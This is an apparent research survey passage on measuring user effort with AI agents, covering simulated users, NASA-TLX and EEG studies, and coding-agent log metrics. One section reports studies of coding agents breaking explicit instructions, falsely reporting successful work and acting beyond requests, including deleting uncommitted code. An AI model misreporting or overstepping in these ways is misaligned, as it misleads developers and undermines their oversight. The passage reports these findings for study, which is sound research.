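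They would also need the broader measure of utility that Shen and colleagues call for, which includes what the user learns. The experiment scores only the plan, so the explanation in round 5 adds nothing to the curve, even if it helps the traveller decide whether to trust the choice of hotel. A flat stretch in the curve may mean either that the user is wasting her time or that she is learning something.

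### How closely simulated users resemble people

These curves also depend on how well GPT-4o imitates a traveller. Shen and colleagues used a simulator from Shao and colleagues, who showed annotators pairs of sessions and asked which one involved a simulated user. When a pair contained one simulated and one real user, annotators could not tell them apart in 26% of judgements. In the rest, they were right 56.9% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

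A more recent simulator did as well. In a blind test reported in *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators correctly classified 51.6% of transcripts as simulated or real. But they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so the result may partly reflect that people are poor at this task.

Researchers find clearer differences when they measure specific behaviours. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with the 451 people who played customers in τ-bench. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and were less likely to blame the agent. On a 0 to 100 index of similarity to human users, which combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Separate groups of people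 scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

Simulated conversations may have roughly the right number of turns even when the messages are unrealistic. Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns and words per turn in simulated and real conversations, but the simulated users asked about twice as many questions. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with an assistant on mathematics problems or documents. In mathematics, people took 7.8 turns on average, and simulators with basic prompts took 5.8 to 7.3. But the simulators wrote nearly 90 words per message, compared with about 16 for people, so token counts from such simulations may be far too high.

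Simulations also become less accurate over several turns. Kim and colleagues built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions and had a language model compare their replies with what the real users wrote next. Similarity was 53.2 out of 100 for a single reply and 44.9 for three consecutive replies. In 52.2% of replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks. The later rounds of an effort curve are therefore likely to be the least realistic, and some of the effort may come from requests that a real user would not make.

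### Whether the results carry over to people

A convincing simulated user can still give a misleading result. The two-stage GPT-4o agent delivered a travel plan in 73.5% of its sessions with the simulated partner, which annotators could hardly distinguish from a person. Real people got a plan every time, and Shao and colleagues found that they preferred it to the autonomous agent's plan in 86% of cases (95% interval 76% to 96%). The sessions with real people were not a direct replication, because they used live search tools and people may favour a plan they helped to make. Still, the difference suggests that GPT-4o's failure to beat its baseline may reflect the simulation more than collaboration.

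In customer service, by contrast, simulation usually overstated the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Because the direction of the error varies, evaluators cannot correct for simulation by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Failures with simulated users can also have different causes from failures with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. The user alone was responsible for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones, often because people misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on the simulation might fix the agent's own mistakes and overlook misunderstandings that make more work for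 real users.

Training a model on real conversations might make simulated users more realistic. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues did this and found that assistants performed substantially worse with the more realistic users. However, a lower score does not prove that a simulator is realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) points out that an assistant can appear to fail because the simulated user left out part of the task. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent did worse with each of four models specialised in simulating users or human-like behaviour than with people. They attributed this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, and at least one simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

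Prompting simulated users to behave more like real people has had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a prompt to make GPT-5-mini behave more like their participants, some behaviours improved but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Dou and colleagues had more success by giving each simulated user a profile of a real person, covering traits such as message length and style of feedback. With these profiles, the rank correlation between assistants' ratings in simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing, at less than 3% of the cost of a human study.

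This is the strongest evidence for simulated users, but it covers averages for 27 groups of conversations rather than individual sessions. Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from real conversations, so the method requires collecting those first. When they used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants on document writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for the interaction, so it identified one very poor assistant but hardly separated the rest.

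Simulation might still be good enough for comparisons, even if the absolute scores are wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found a given change had a similar effect on participants and their simulated twins. But comparisons can depend on the simulator. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent and a team of agents tied on one set of tasks, but the team led by 10 points when a different model played the user. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4's two usability drops is only slightly larger, at 14 percentage points, and comes from a single simulator.

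Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For collaborative effort scaling, human testing would be most useful for the usability drop, which assumes that people leave after a certain number of rounds with low progress ratings. Shen and colleagues have not checked this assumption against when real users give up.

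## Measuring mental load with questionnaires, reaction times and sensors

Counts of rounds, tokens or minutes do not measure how hard a person is thinking. Researchers measure mental load more directly by asking people about it afterwards, giving them a second task to do while they work, or recording signals from the body. Studies from 2026 applied all three methods to people programming with AI. Some found more load with AI and some found less, partly because the instruments measure different things.

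### The three instruments

NASA researchers developed the most widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in the 1980s. After finishing a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure
- performance, where a high score means she thinks she did badly
- effort
- frustration

The original method gave the scales different weights, but researchers now commonly add or average them. If the Myrtle Beach traveller answers 70, 5, 40, 30, 60 and 35, her total is 240 out of 600. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic TLX* that no total marks the point at which a task becomes too much. Researchers therefore usually have the same people rate two versions of a task and compare the results. The total can hide a trade-off, since an agent that saves ten points of effort and adds ten points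 of frustration leaves it unchanged. The ratings also depend on what the person remembers after the task.

The detection-response task, widely used to study distracted drivers, does not rely on the person's memory. A small motor on her shoulder or arm buzzes every three to five seconds, and she presses a button attached to her thumb as soon as she feels it. When the main task takes more of her attention, she reacts more slowly or misses the buzz. Researchers discard reactions faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and count anything slower than 2.5 seconds as a miss. The method gives a measurement every few seconds, but responding to the buzz can itself raise the mental load.

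Sensors don't require the person to do anything extra. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. To estimate load, researchers often compare two kinds of brain wave:

θ/α ratio = theta power at the front of the head ÷ alpha power further back

Theta waves have a frequency of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and alpha waves about 8 to 12. As work becomes more demanding, theta usually rises and alpha falls, so the ratio goes up. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, drew on earlier research to predict how this and other signals respond to load:

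| Signal | Expected change under higher load |
|---|---|
| θ/α ratio | Rises |
| Variation in the time between heartbeats | Falls |
| Average skin conductance, which reflects arousal | Rises |
| Blink rate while reading | Falls |

None of these signals is specific to thinking. Stress and physical movement also affect the heart and skin, and a loose wristband can change the readings even when nothing in the wearer's body has changed.

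### Slower reactions but similar ratings

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used the detection-response task to study how people read code. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini on a second monitor. After reading each program, they answered four questions about it without Gemini, with the code still on the screen. They responded to the buzz both while reading and while answering, and then filled in the NASA-TLX.

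Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI, but the NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on about half of the quizzes, so the questions were probably too easy to show a difference in understanding.

White and colleagues describe the result as an 11.2% increase in workload, but nobody knows how much extra load a given delay represents, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Each student worked under both conditions, and the researchers varied which programs came with AI. Students also missed slightly more buzzes with AI (7%) than without it (3%). The average reaction time excludes misses, so it may understate the difference.

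The evidence is weaker for the study's other main claim, that students did not notice the extra load. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times to analyse but only about 120 questionnaires, six from each student, so a modest difference in the ratings would have been much harder to detect. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which everyone took without AI, so someone who found reading with Gemini tiring might have rated the whole task by how the quiz went. Asking for a rating straight after the reading would have been a fairer test.

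### The second window and the quiz

Some of the slowing must come from handling a second window. Students used the second monitor only when they had AI, and they then had to think of a question, look from one screen to the other, read an explanation as well as the code, and compare the two. Typing does not explain the difference, because the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. With those periods included, the figure would have been 13.5%.

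The results for different program lengths also suggest that using the tool adds mental load. Reactions were 8.9% slower with Gemini for programs of about 30 lines and 9.5% slower for those of about 70 lines. The slowdown was larger for medium-length programs, at 15.2%, but mainly because students reacted unusually fast to the buzz when they read those programs without AI. If Gemini had made the code easier to follow, the slowdown should have been smaller for longer programs, where its help could have offset more of the added load.

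However, the study cannot show how much of the slowing came from switching screens and how much from working with an AI. That would take a third condition, such as a page of ordinary documentation on the second monitor. Many programmers now use assistants inside their code editor, which requires less switching, so the slowing could be smaller for them.

Reactions were 12.7% slower with AI during the reading. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when no one had a second window that could explain the delay. White and colleagues suggest that Gemini had spared students some of the work of tracing through the code, so they understood it less well and had to work harder to answer the quiz questions. Students scored no higher with AI than without it.

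The students may also have been tired, since they took the quiz right after the reading and rested only after the questionnaire. A break before the quiz would help separate the two explanations, because a few minutes' rest should relieve tiredness but not fix a poor grasp of the code. Until someone tries this, the quiz scores are a good reason to suspect that AI weakened the students' understanding, but they do not confirm it.

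### Ratings from four days at SAP

Writing short programs in a laboratory is very different from a developer's normal day. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) followed 21 professional developers at two offices of the software company SAP for four days in the second quarter of 2025. The developers kept a paper diary, noting when each task started and ended, whether they had used generative AI, and how high the mental load was on a scale from 1 to 7. They also wore a wristband that recorded their pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement.

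Developers rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjusting for task length, task type (mainly development, collaboration or something else) and differences between developers in their ratings. One point is a large difference on this scale, since development work scored only 0.6 points higher than collaboration.

The same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort than working without it. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that overall impressions give more weight to recent or striking experiences, while a diary records each task separately. But both answers could be accurate, because the developers chose when to use AI.

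Suppose a developer has a difficult bug to fix and a routine change to make. Fixing the bug would rate 6 for mental load without AI and rates 5 with it, so the developer uses AI for that task. The routine change rates 4, and the developer makes it alone. The diary then shows an average load of 5 for tasks with AI and 4 for tasks without, although AI reduced the load of fixing the bug by a point.

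Adjusting for the type of work doesn't solve this, since both tasks count as development. The estimate therefore cannot show that AI caused the higher ratings. A causal test would have to assign tasks at random, as the METR trial did for completion time. In separate sessions with set tasks, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reduced perceived workload when developers used it in a way that suited the task.

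The diary also recorded AI use only as yes or no, so accepting one line of suggested code counted the same as spending an hour correcting a long program. Today's agents do much more of the work than most tools did in early 2025, so the one-point difference may not apply to them.

### What the wristband added

The type of task, its length and the use of AI together explained 32.4% of the variation in the developers' ratings. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues then tested whether any of 11 measures from the wristband could improve on this. Only the variability of skin temperature did, explaining a further 1.4% of the variation. Heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance added almost nothing.

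Even the temperature result is hard to interpret. Skin temperature was steadier during tasks that developers rated more demanding, which could simply mean they sat still. The result was no longer significant when the researchers grouped the seven-point ratings into low, medium and high. In an earlier field study, the same researchers had found a link with average temperature rather than with its steadiness.

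Wristbands may still be able to measure mental load at work. They were judged against the developers' own ratings, and if people overlook some of their effort, as White and colleagues believe, even an accurate sensor's readings would not match those ratings. The more likely problem is that many other things affect the body during an office day. In laboratories, where researchers can control these influences, wearable sensors have distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. For now, an evaluator who wants to know how demanding an agent is in everyday use would learn more from a short rating after each task than from a wristband.

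### When the brain signal goes down

The biometric study by Burelli and colleagues suggests the opposite. In it, 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen each wrote two small Java programs from diagrams, with 20 minutes per program. Each student could use ChatGPT for one program and had to write the other alone.

The θ/α ratio was lower with AI, which suggests less load. The difference was clear in the first task but absent in the second. In the second task, students with AI blinked more, and when people are reading from a screen, more blinking also suggests less load. Heart rate variability and skin conductance did not differ significantly, although only the 34 students in Bari provided these signals.

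AI use and task order together explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratio, far less than differences between students did. No student did the same task both with and without AI, so the comparison within each task was between different people. The researchers tested ten measures, and a different one stood out in each task. They corrected for multiple tests only within each type of signal, so one of the two results could be due to chance.

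A lower θ/α ratio can mean that a student found the work easier or that they stopped doing it. A student who asks ChatGPT about a confusing part of the diagram, gets a clear answer and finishes the program with less strain might have a lower ratio than someone working alone. So might a student who gives ChatGPT the whole task, waits, and pastes in the code without reading it.

Burelli and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the change as reduced engagement, but their data fit either one. They graded the finished programs, and a student can submit a correct program without being able to explain or change it, particularly if ChatGPT wrote most of it. Researchers need separate evidence of what the person understood to interpret a drop in load.

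AI may also change what a sensor reading indicates. When students worked alone, those with higher average skin conductance early in the task tended to write better programs, but this relationship disappeared with AI. A measure that tracks performance in people working alone may therefore be a poor proxy once an agent does part of the job, so researchers would have to test it again.

These results may be compatible with those of White and colleagues. In Bari and Copenhagen, ChatGPT could write code that students would otherwise have written themselves. In the reading experiment, the code already existed, and Gemini gave students more text to read. AI could easily reduce load in the first case and increase it in the second.

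### Comparing an agent with a chatbot

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found that students had a higher mental load when programming with an agent than with a chatbot, even though the agent takes over more of the work. The eleven students programmed for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot Chat, which suggests changes for the user to make, and for 20 minutes with the Cursor agent, which edits the files itself. Each student used one tool on their own project and the other on unfamiliar code.

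The researchers compared each student's θ/α ratio with its level at rest. On the students' own projects, the typical ratio was about 2.6 times the resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with the chatbot. On unfamiliar code, it was 1.6 times with the agent and 1.3 times with the chatbot. The gap was widest when students were writing prompts or trying out the running program. With the agent, they wrote less code but had to describe larger changes and check whether these worked.

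Schutz and colleagues also used EEG to look for motivation by comparing alpha waves on the left and right sides of the forehead, a common measure of whether someone is drawn towards an activity or away from it. With the agent, this measure stayed close to neutral, even on students' own projects, and the researchers concluded that students cared less about the outcome. If so, a person can have a high load without being involved in the work, or a low load even when the work is hard.

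The sample is too small to establish either result. Only three students provided usable EEG while using the agent on their own projects, and the researchers describe the brain data without statistical tests. No one worked without AI, so the study also cannot show whether either tool was more demanding than programming without AI.

### Forecasting load with simulated people

All these instruments need human participants. Kuo and colleagues' Synthetic TLX instead uses a language-model agent to predict the scores people would give on the NASA-TLX. The agent judges how the work would feel to a person, whereas Hu and colleagues' Agent-KLM counts the agent's own work.

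To test the forecasts, 162 people each did one of three kinds of task: writing an email from information in an attachment, buying items on a website, or solving a mystery by asking a chatbot for files. Everyone did a basic, a more complex and a badly presented version of their task. In the email task, for instance, the complex attachment had more details to sort through, and the badly presented one was an unformatted block of text with irrelevant passages.

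The researchers tried four ways of prompting the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best was to have it imagine being a human and actually do the task before rating it. These are the average totals out of 600:

| Task | Rated by | Basic | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Agent | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
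| Website | Agent | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Agent | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The agent correctly predicted that complexity and bad presentation would both make each task more demanding. It was much worse at predicting which would matter more. In the website task, people found bad presentation harder than complexity, but the agent predicted the reverse. It also reversed the order in the email task, although the difference between people's ratings was not significant. In the chatbot task it got the order right, but by a margin that was not significant.

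One of the website's problems was that product names appeared only when the user moved the mouse over a picture. The agent did not mention this in its explanations. Kuo and colleagues think such oversights may explain some of the wrong predictions.

The study's headline figure is a correlation of 0.834 between the agent's scores and people's scores in the chatbot task. It comes from 54 pairs of averages, which cover all six scales as well as the different versions of the task. An agent could therefore achieve a fairly high correlation just by scoring the mystery-solving task higher for mental effort than for physical effort. This would not help a designer choose between two versions of the task.

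In the email and chatbot tasks, the agent's totals were also less than half the human totals. Kuo and colleagues show that a simple formula can convert the agent's scores to the human scale, but they fitted and tested it on the same ratings. To use it, a designer would first need to collect some human ratings, and the formula might not work for a new task.

Synthetic TLX could still be useful for checking whether a new feature adds load to an existing product. It is less suited to choices agent designers often face, such as whether to ask the user five questions at the start or give her a longer explanation at the end. Kuo and colleagues present it as a way to improve designs before testing them with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

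### Wasteful and useful load

The complex and badly presented versions correspond to a distinction in cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject, and extraneous load comes from how someone presents it. Early versions of the theory added a third kind, germane load, for the effort that goes into learning. John Sweller, who originated the theory, later redefined germane load as the mental capacity a person devotes to the intrinsic difficulty.

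For the Myrtle Beach traveller, deciding whether a quiet hotel is worth a longer walk to the beach is intrinsically difficult, but thinking it through helps her work out what she wants from the trip. Searching a two-page itinerary for the check-in time is extraneous effort that teaches her nothing. The NASA-TLX, the buzzer and the EEG could all register more load in both cases, but none of them measures how much of that load was useful.

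People sometimes take on extra load because they care about the result. In the study by Schutz and colleagues, load was higher when students worked on their own projects than on unfamiliar code, although they knew their own code better. The difference appeared mainly while they were reading code or the AI's output. Schutz and colleagues suggest that students put more effort into understanding changes to their own software. This is only a possible explanation, because for each tool, different students worked on their own projects and on the unfamiliar code. Even so, a designer who treated all load as a fault would have tried to remove that effort.

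The comments White and colleagues collected show the same mixture. Most students used Gemini to get an overview and then checked its explanation against the code, which takes attention but is also how they would catch a mistake. About a quarter let the explanation replace most of their reading. One student complained of spending longer on the AI's excessive text and missing vital information that the code would have provided. The average reaction time combines the effects of careful checking and of reading unnecessary text.

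Minimizing load would therefore reward the wrong behaviour, because the easiest agent to work with is one whose output the person accepts without reading. The data scientist whom Shen and colleagues describe would have spent little effort with such an agent, but would still have missed the wrong assumptions in the report. Maximizing load would be no better, since an agent could increase it by writing badly.

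Designers also cannot simply remove extraneous load and leave intrinsic load alone, because the line between them is not always clear. In the complex version of the chatbot task, the file numbers kept changing and advertisements appeared in the replies. Kuo and colleagues classify this as intrinsic complexity, but a designer could remove both without changing the mystery. It is more practical to ask whether removing a particular demand would make the person understand less or have less control over the result.

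Evaluators can test whether mental effort is useful by changing one demand at a time. Suppose an agent moves the check-in time to the top of the itinerary. If the traveller's load falls and she can still explain why she chose the hotel, searching for the time was wasted effort. The agent might then leave out its reasons for recommending the hotel. If her load falls again but she can no longer judge whether the hotel suits her, she needed those reasons. Evaluators should also keep measuring after the session, when she has to use or change the plan, because the students in White and colleagues' study were still reacting more slowly once they no longer had Gemini.

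## Reading confusion and correction from interaction logs

Questionnaires, buzzers and sensors require people who have agreed to take part in a study, but most agent software already logs its sessions. The logs contain signs of trouble, such as users correcting the agent, stopping it halfway, asking what it meant or deleting what it wrote. Shen and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of effort in what users write. Edit histories, the time between messages and requests for clarification can add to that evidence. These traces come from people doing their own work, often in thousands of sessions. But the logs record only what people did, so researchers have to infer why.

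### From a message to a rate

To turn a log into a measure, researchers define an event, label whether it occurred at each opportunity, compare a sample of the labels with people's judgements, and divide the number of events by the number of opportunities.

Suppose the event is pushback, a message that corrects, rejects or redirects the agent's work. After her opening request, the Myrtle Beach traveller sends five more messages:

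| What the agent has just done | What she writes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a motel on the main road | That by "quiet" she meant quiet at night | Correction |
| Found a hotel by the beach | That it should add a restaurant | No pushback |
| Added a steakhouse | That it should take the steakhouse out | Rejection |
| Sent a booking link | That the link gives an error | Failure report |
| Repaired the link | That she would rather go to the mountains | Correction |

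*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) uses these four labels for programming sessions. A simple rule can detect some events, such as a user stopping the agent, because the software records them. Pushback needs interpretation, since "no" can reject a draft or answer a question. A language model therefore reads each message together with the conversation before it.

To check the model, two people label the same messages independently. Suppose they agree on the first four, but one calls the last message a correction and the other calls it a new request. They discuss it, settle on a correction, and count how often the model's labels match the agreed ones. The rate is then

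pushback rate = messages that push back ÷ messages that follow the agent's work = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

If they had settled on a new request, the same log would have given 60%. The traveller had changed her mind, and the agent had done nothing wrong before that message. In their instructions, Baumann and colleagues count a change of direction as a correction, so their pushback rate is not a rate of agent errors.

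### Pushback, interruptions and questions in SWE-chat

SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, including more than 229,000 user messages. It comes from 589 developers working on over 700 public software projects. They had all installed Entire, a tool that logs each session and links it to the code the developer then commits, meaning saves to the project's history. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the following rates cover only those:

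| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| User pushes back on the agent's work | 45.7% |
| User interrupts the agent while it is working | 4.5% |
| Agent stops to ask for clarification | About 3% |

The pushback rate was similar whether the agent wrote all of the committed code or none of it. Across the whole dataset, it varied much more with the subject of the work, reaching 74% for user interfaces. One reason may be that people often cannot say what they want from a layout until they see one.

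The reported figures are more precise than the labels justify. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94.4% of 90 cases, so the definition is reasonably clear. But the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed labels in only 79 of 100 cases, and identified the exact type in 67. A stronger model got 83 right, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper one because each label requires reading the whole conversation up to that point.

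An accuracy of 79% does not distinguish false alarms from misses. The true pushback rate would be about 25% if every error were a false alarm and about 67% if every error were a miss. Errors of both kinds would partly cancel out, so the true rate could still be close to the reported 46%.

The 3% figure is also hard to judge because a log doesn't show which questions the agent needed to ask. In AppWorld-UL, the designers know those questions, so they can tell when an agent asks too few. Some of the corrections in SWE-chat would have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first, but others came from wishes the developer formed only after seeing the result. Baumann and colleagues did not separate the two.

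### How much of the agent's code survives

Programming logs offer another trace, because researchers can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues replay the agent's edits in order, mark each line it added, and look for those lines in the committed version. They calculate two rates:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

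survival rate = agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines left when it finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the developer commits 72 of those, coding efficiency is 60% and the survival rate is 72%. Only coding efficiency penalises the agent for rewriting its own code.

In SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate 65.4%. Most of the loss was code that developers removed before committing, which made up 29.8% of everything the agents wrote. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 left no trace in the commit, which suggests that little of the removed code returned in another form.

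Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first release of the dataset, in April 2026, and 15 points higher in the release five months later. Between the releases, the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase does not show that agents improved by that much.

Code can also survive because nobody checked it closely. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when the person and agent both contributed. But an automatic security scan found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. Developers may have kept more of the vibe-coded output because they checked less of it, though the projects may also have differed. A single type of weakness accounted for a third of the scanner's findings.

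Nor is deleted code always wasted effort, since a rough version can show a developer that the approach is wrong.

The dataset is probably missing the worst sessions. If a developer discards everything the agent did, there is no commit, and the log is not included. Baumann and colleagues expect this omission to make agents look more efficient than they are.

### What went wrong in 20,574 sessions

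A pushback rate does not show what users were objecting to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for misalignment in 5,785 SWE-chat sessions and 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory. It defines misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may concern an instruction in the third. It proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second check by the same model kept 16,118. The first pass had often flagged behaviour that the model judged to be bad but the developer had not complained about. It had also attributed faults to agents when the log lacked the evidence to confirm them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

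Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven types. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several:

| What the agent did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Marked a task as done without the approval the developer had asked for |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
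| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Announced a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke tests that had passed before |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed the code in response to a question |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | Used the wrong file path |

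Misreporting is the type most directly linked to confusion, because a developer who believes a false report is wrong about what the agent has done. It is also hard to detect from logs, since an episode counts only if the developer discovers that the report was false and says so.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. The study does not measure the amount of effort, so an episode that made the developer reread one message counts the same as one that took up an afternoon. Severity was also the least reliable label, as the model's label matched the experts' in only 64% of cases.

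Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The other 90.7% may include many successful fixes, because people are more likely to report a problem than to confirm a fix.

The 91.5% figure is also partly a result of how an episode is defined. If an agent notices and repairs its own mistake before the developer complains, there is usually no episode to count, so the figure cannot show that agents rarely correct themselves.

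The overall rate also depends heavily on definitions. Tang and colleagues found about one episode per 20 user messages in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions came from the April version of SWE-chat, in which, they note, users pushed back in 41% of turns. The rates differ partly because one episode can cover several complaints and because the second check removed nearly half of the candidates, but the two studies also counted different things. An evaluator comparing two agents has to use the same definition and labelling model for both.

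Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. This shift may mean only that agents improved faster at programming than at following instructions.

### Predicting a breakdown from the request

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict trouble before the model replied, when it might still be possible to spare the user a repair. They first labelled how people and chatbots establish that they understand each other. In logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, 18% of users' messages were repairs, compared with 3% in conversations where a person played the assistant, though those conversations also involved different tasks.

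Some users start a new session instead of correcting a problem in the current one. Among people with several ChatGPT sessions in the data, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. A company that counts sessions would record each of these as a return visit.

Breakdowns also tended to follow earlier breakdowns. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of user messages signalled a breakdown, compared with 30% when the previous message had signalled one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding failure, but a request that is hard to explain, or that the model cannot fulfil, would produce several complaints in a row even if the first didn't cause the others.

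They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on messages labelled with what the user did next. Given only a user's message, it predicts whether the user's next message will build on the answer, clear something up or signal a breakdown. It scored an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roughly, given one message that led to a certain reaction and one that did not, it ranked the first higher 61% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, working from a few examples, scored 0.51.

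A score of 0.61 is too low to rely on for a single conversation. It is low partly because many breakdowns depend on the reply, which is not in the model's input. The model can detect only breakdowns that begin with the request, such as when a user writes "I need to remove a heart" and gives no context.

Shaikh and colleagues then used the predictions to decide when to tell a model to ask a question. This raised the model's score on their own benchmark to 54%, while older models without the instruction averaged 23%. However, they had used the same kind of predictor to choose the benchmark's tasks, and no users took part. No one has yet tested whether such questions would save people from having to make repairs.

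### Why experienced users interrupt more

Imai and colleagues found more user repairs in costly sessions, which makes corrections look like a sign of trouble. Interruptions can also be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without asking permission | About 20% | Over 40% |
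| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise, which would explain why users who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

The reading is plausible, but Anthropic itself gives other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. New users also had to approve every action under Claude Code's settings, so part of the change may come from people discovering those settings. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because people who found the tool frustrating may have left before they became experienced.

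The size of the change is open to interpretation too. The Decoder, reporting on the same study, wrote in a heading that experienced users don't intervene much more often. An increase from 5% to 9% of turns is nearly a doubling, but experienced users still leave the agent alone in 91% of turns.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that users were supplying missing information or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. These last two groups look like successful handovers, but a measure that counts interruptions as trouble would include them.

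SWE-chat reports that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. Stopping an agent at that point loses little and can prevent a lot of unwanted work.

The two sources differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, whereas in SWE-chat users interrupted more often than Claude asked. The studies cover different users and periods, and they may use different definitions. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is the agent using a special tool to present a question with options, so its count may leave out questions asked in ordinary text.

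### What silence means

A user who says nothing about the agent's work may be satisfied, or may have stopped paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so users could be reading them carefully and still approving nearly all of them.

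An experiment described in the same article suggests otherwise. During a coding study, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, an evaluator who treated each approval as agreement would have been wrong in most of these cases. Automatic approval has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, so its use on those plans no longer shows that a user chose to trust the agent.

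Silence can also mean that the user has given up, as novices did more often than other users in Anthropic's study of expertise. If a novice leaves after one bad answer, while an expert corrects the agent five times and gets what she wants, ranking sessions by pushback alone would rate the novice's session as better.

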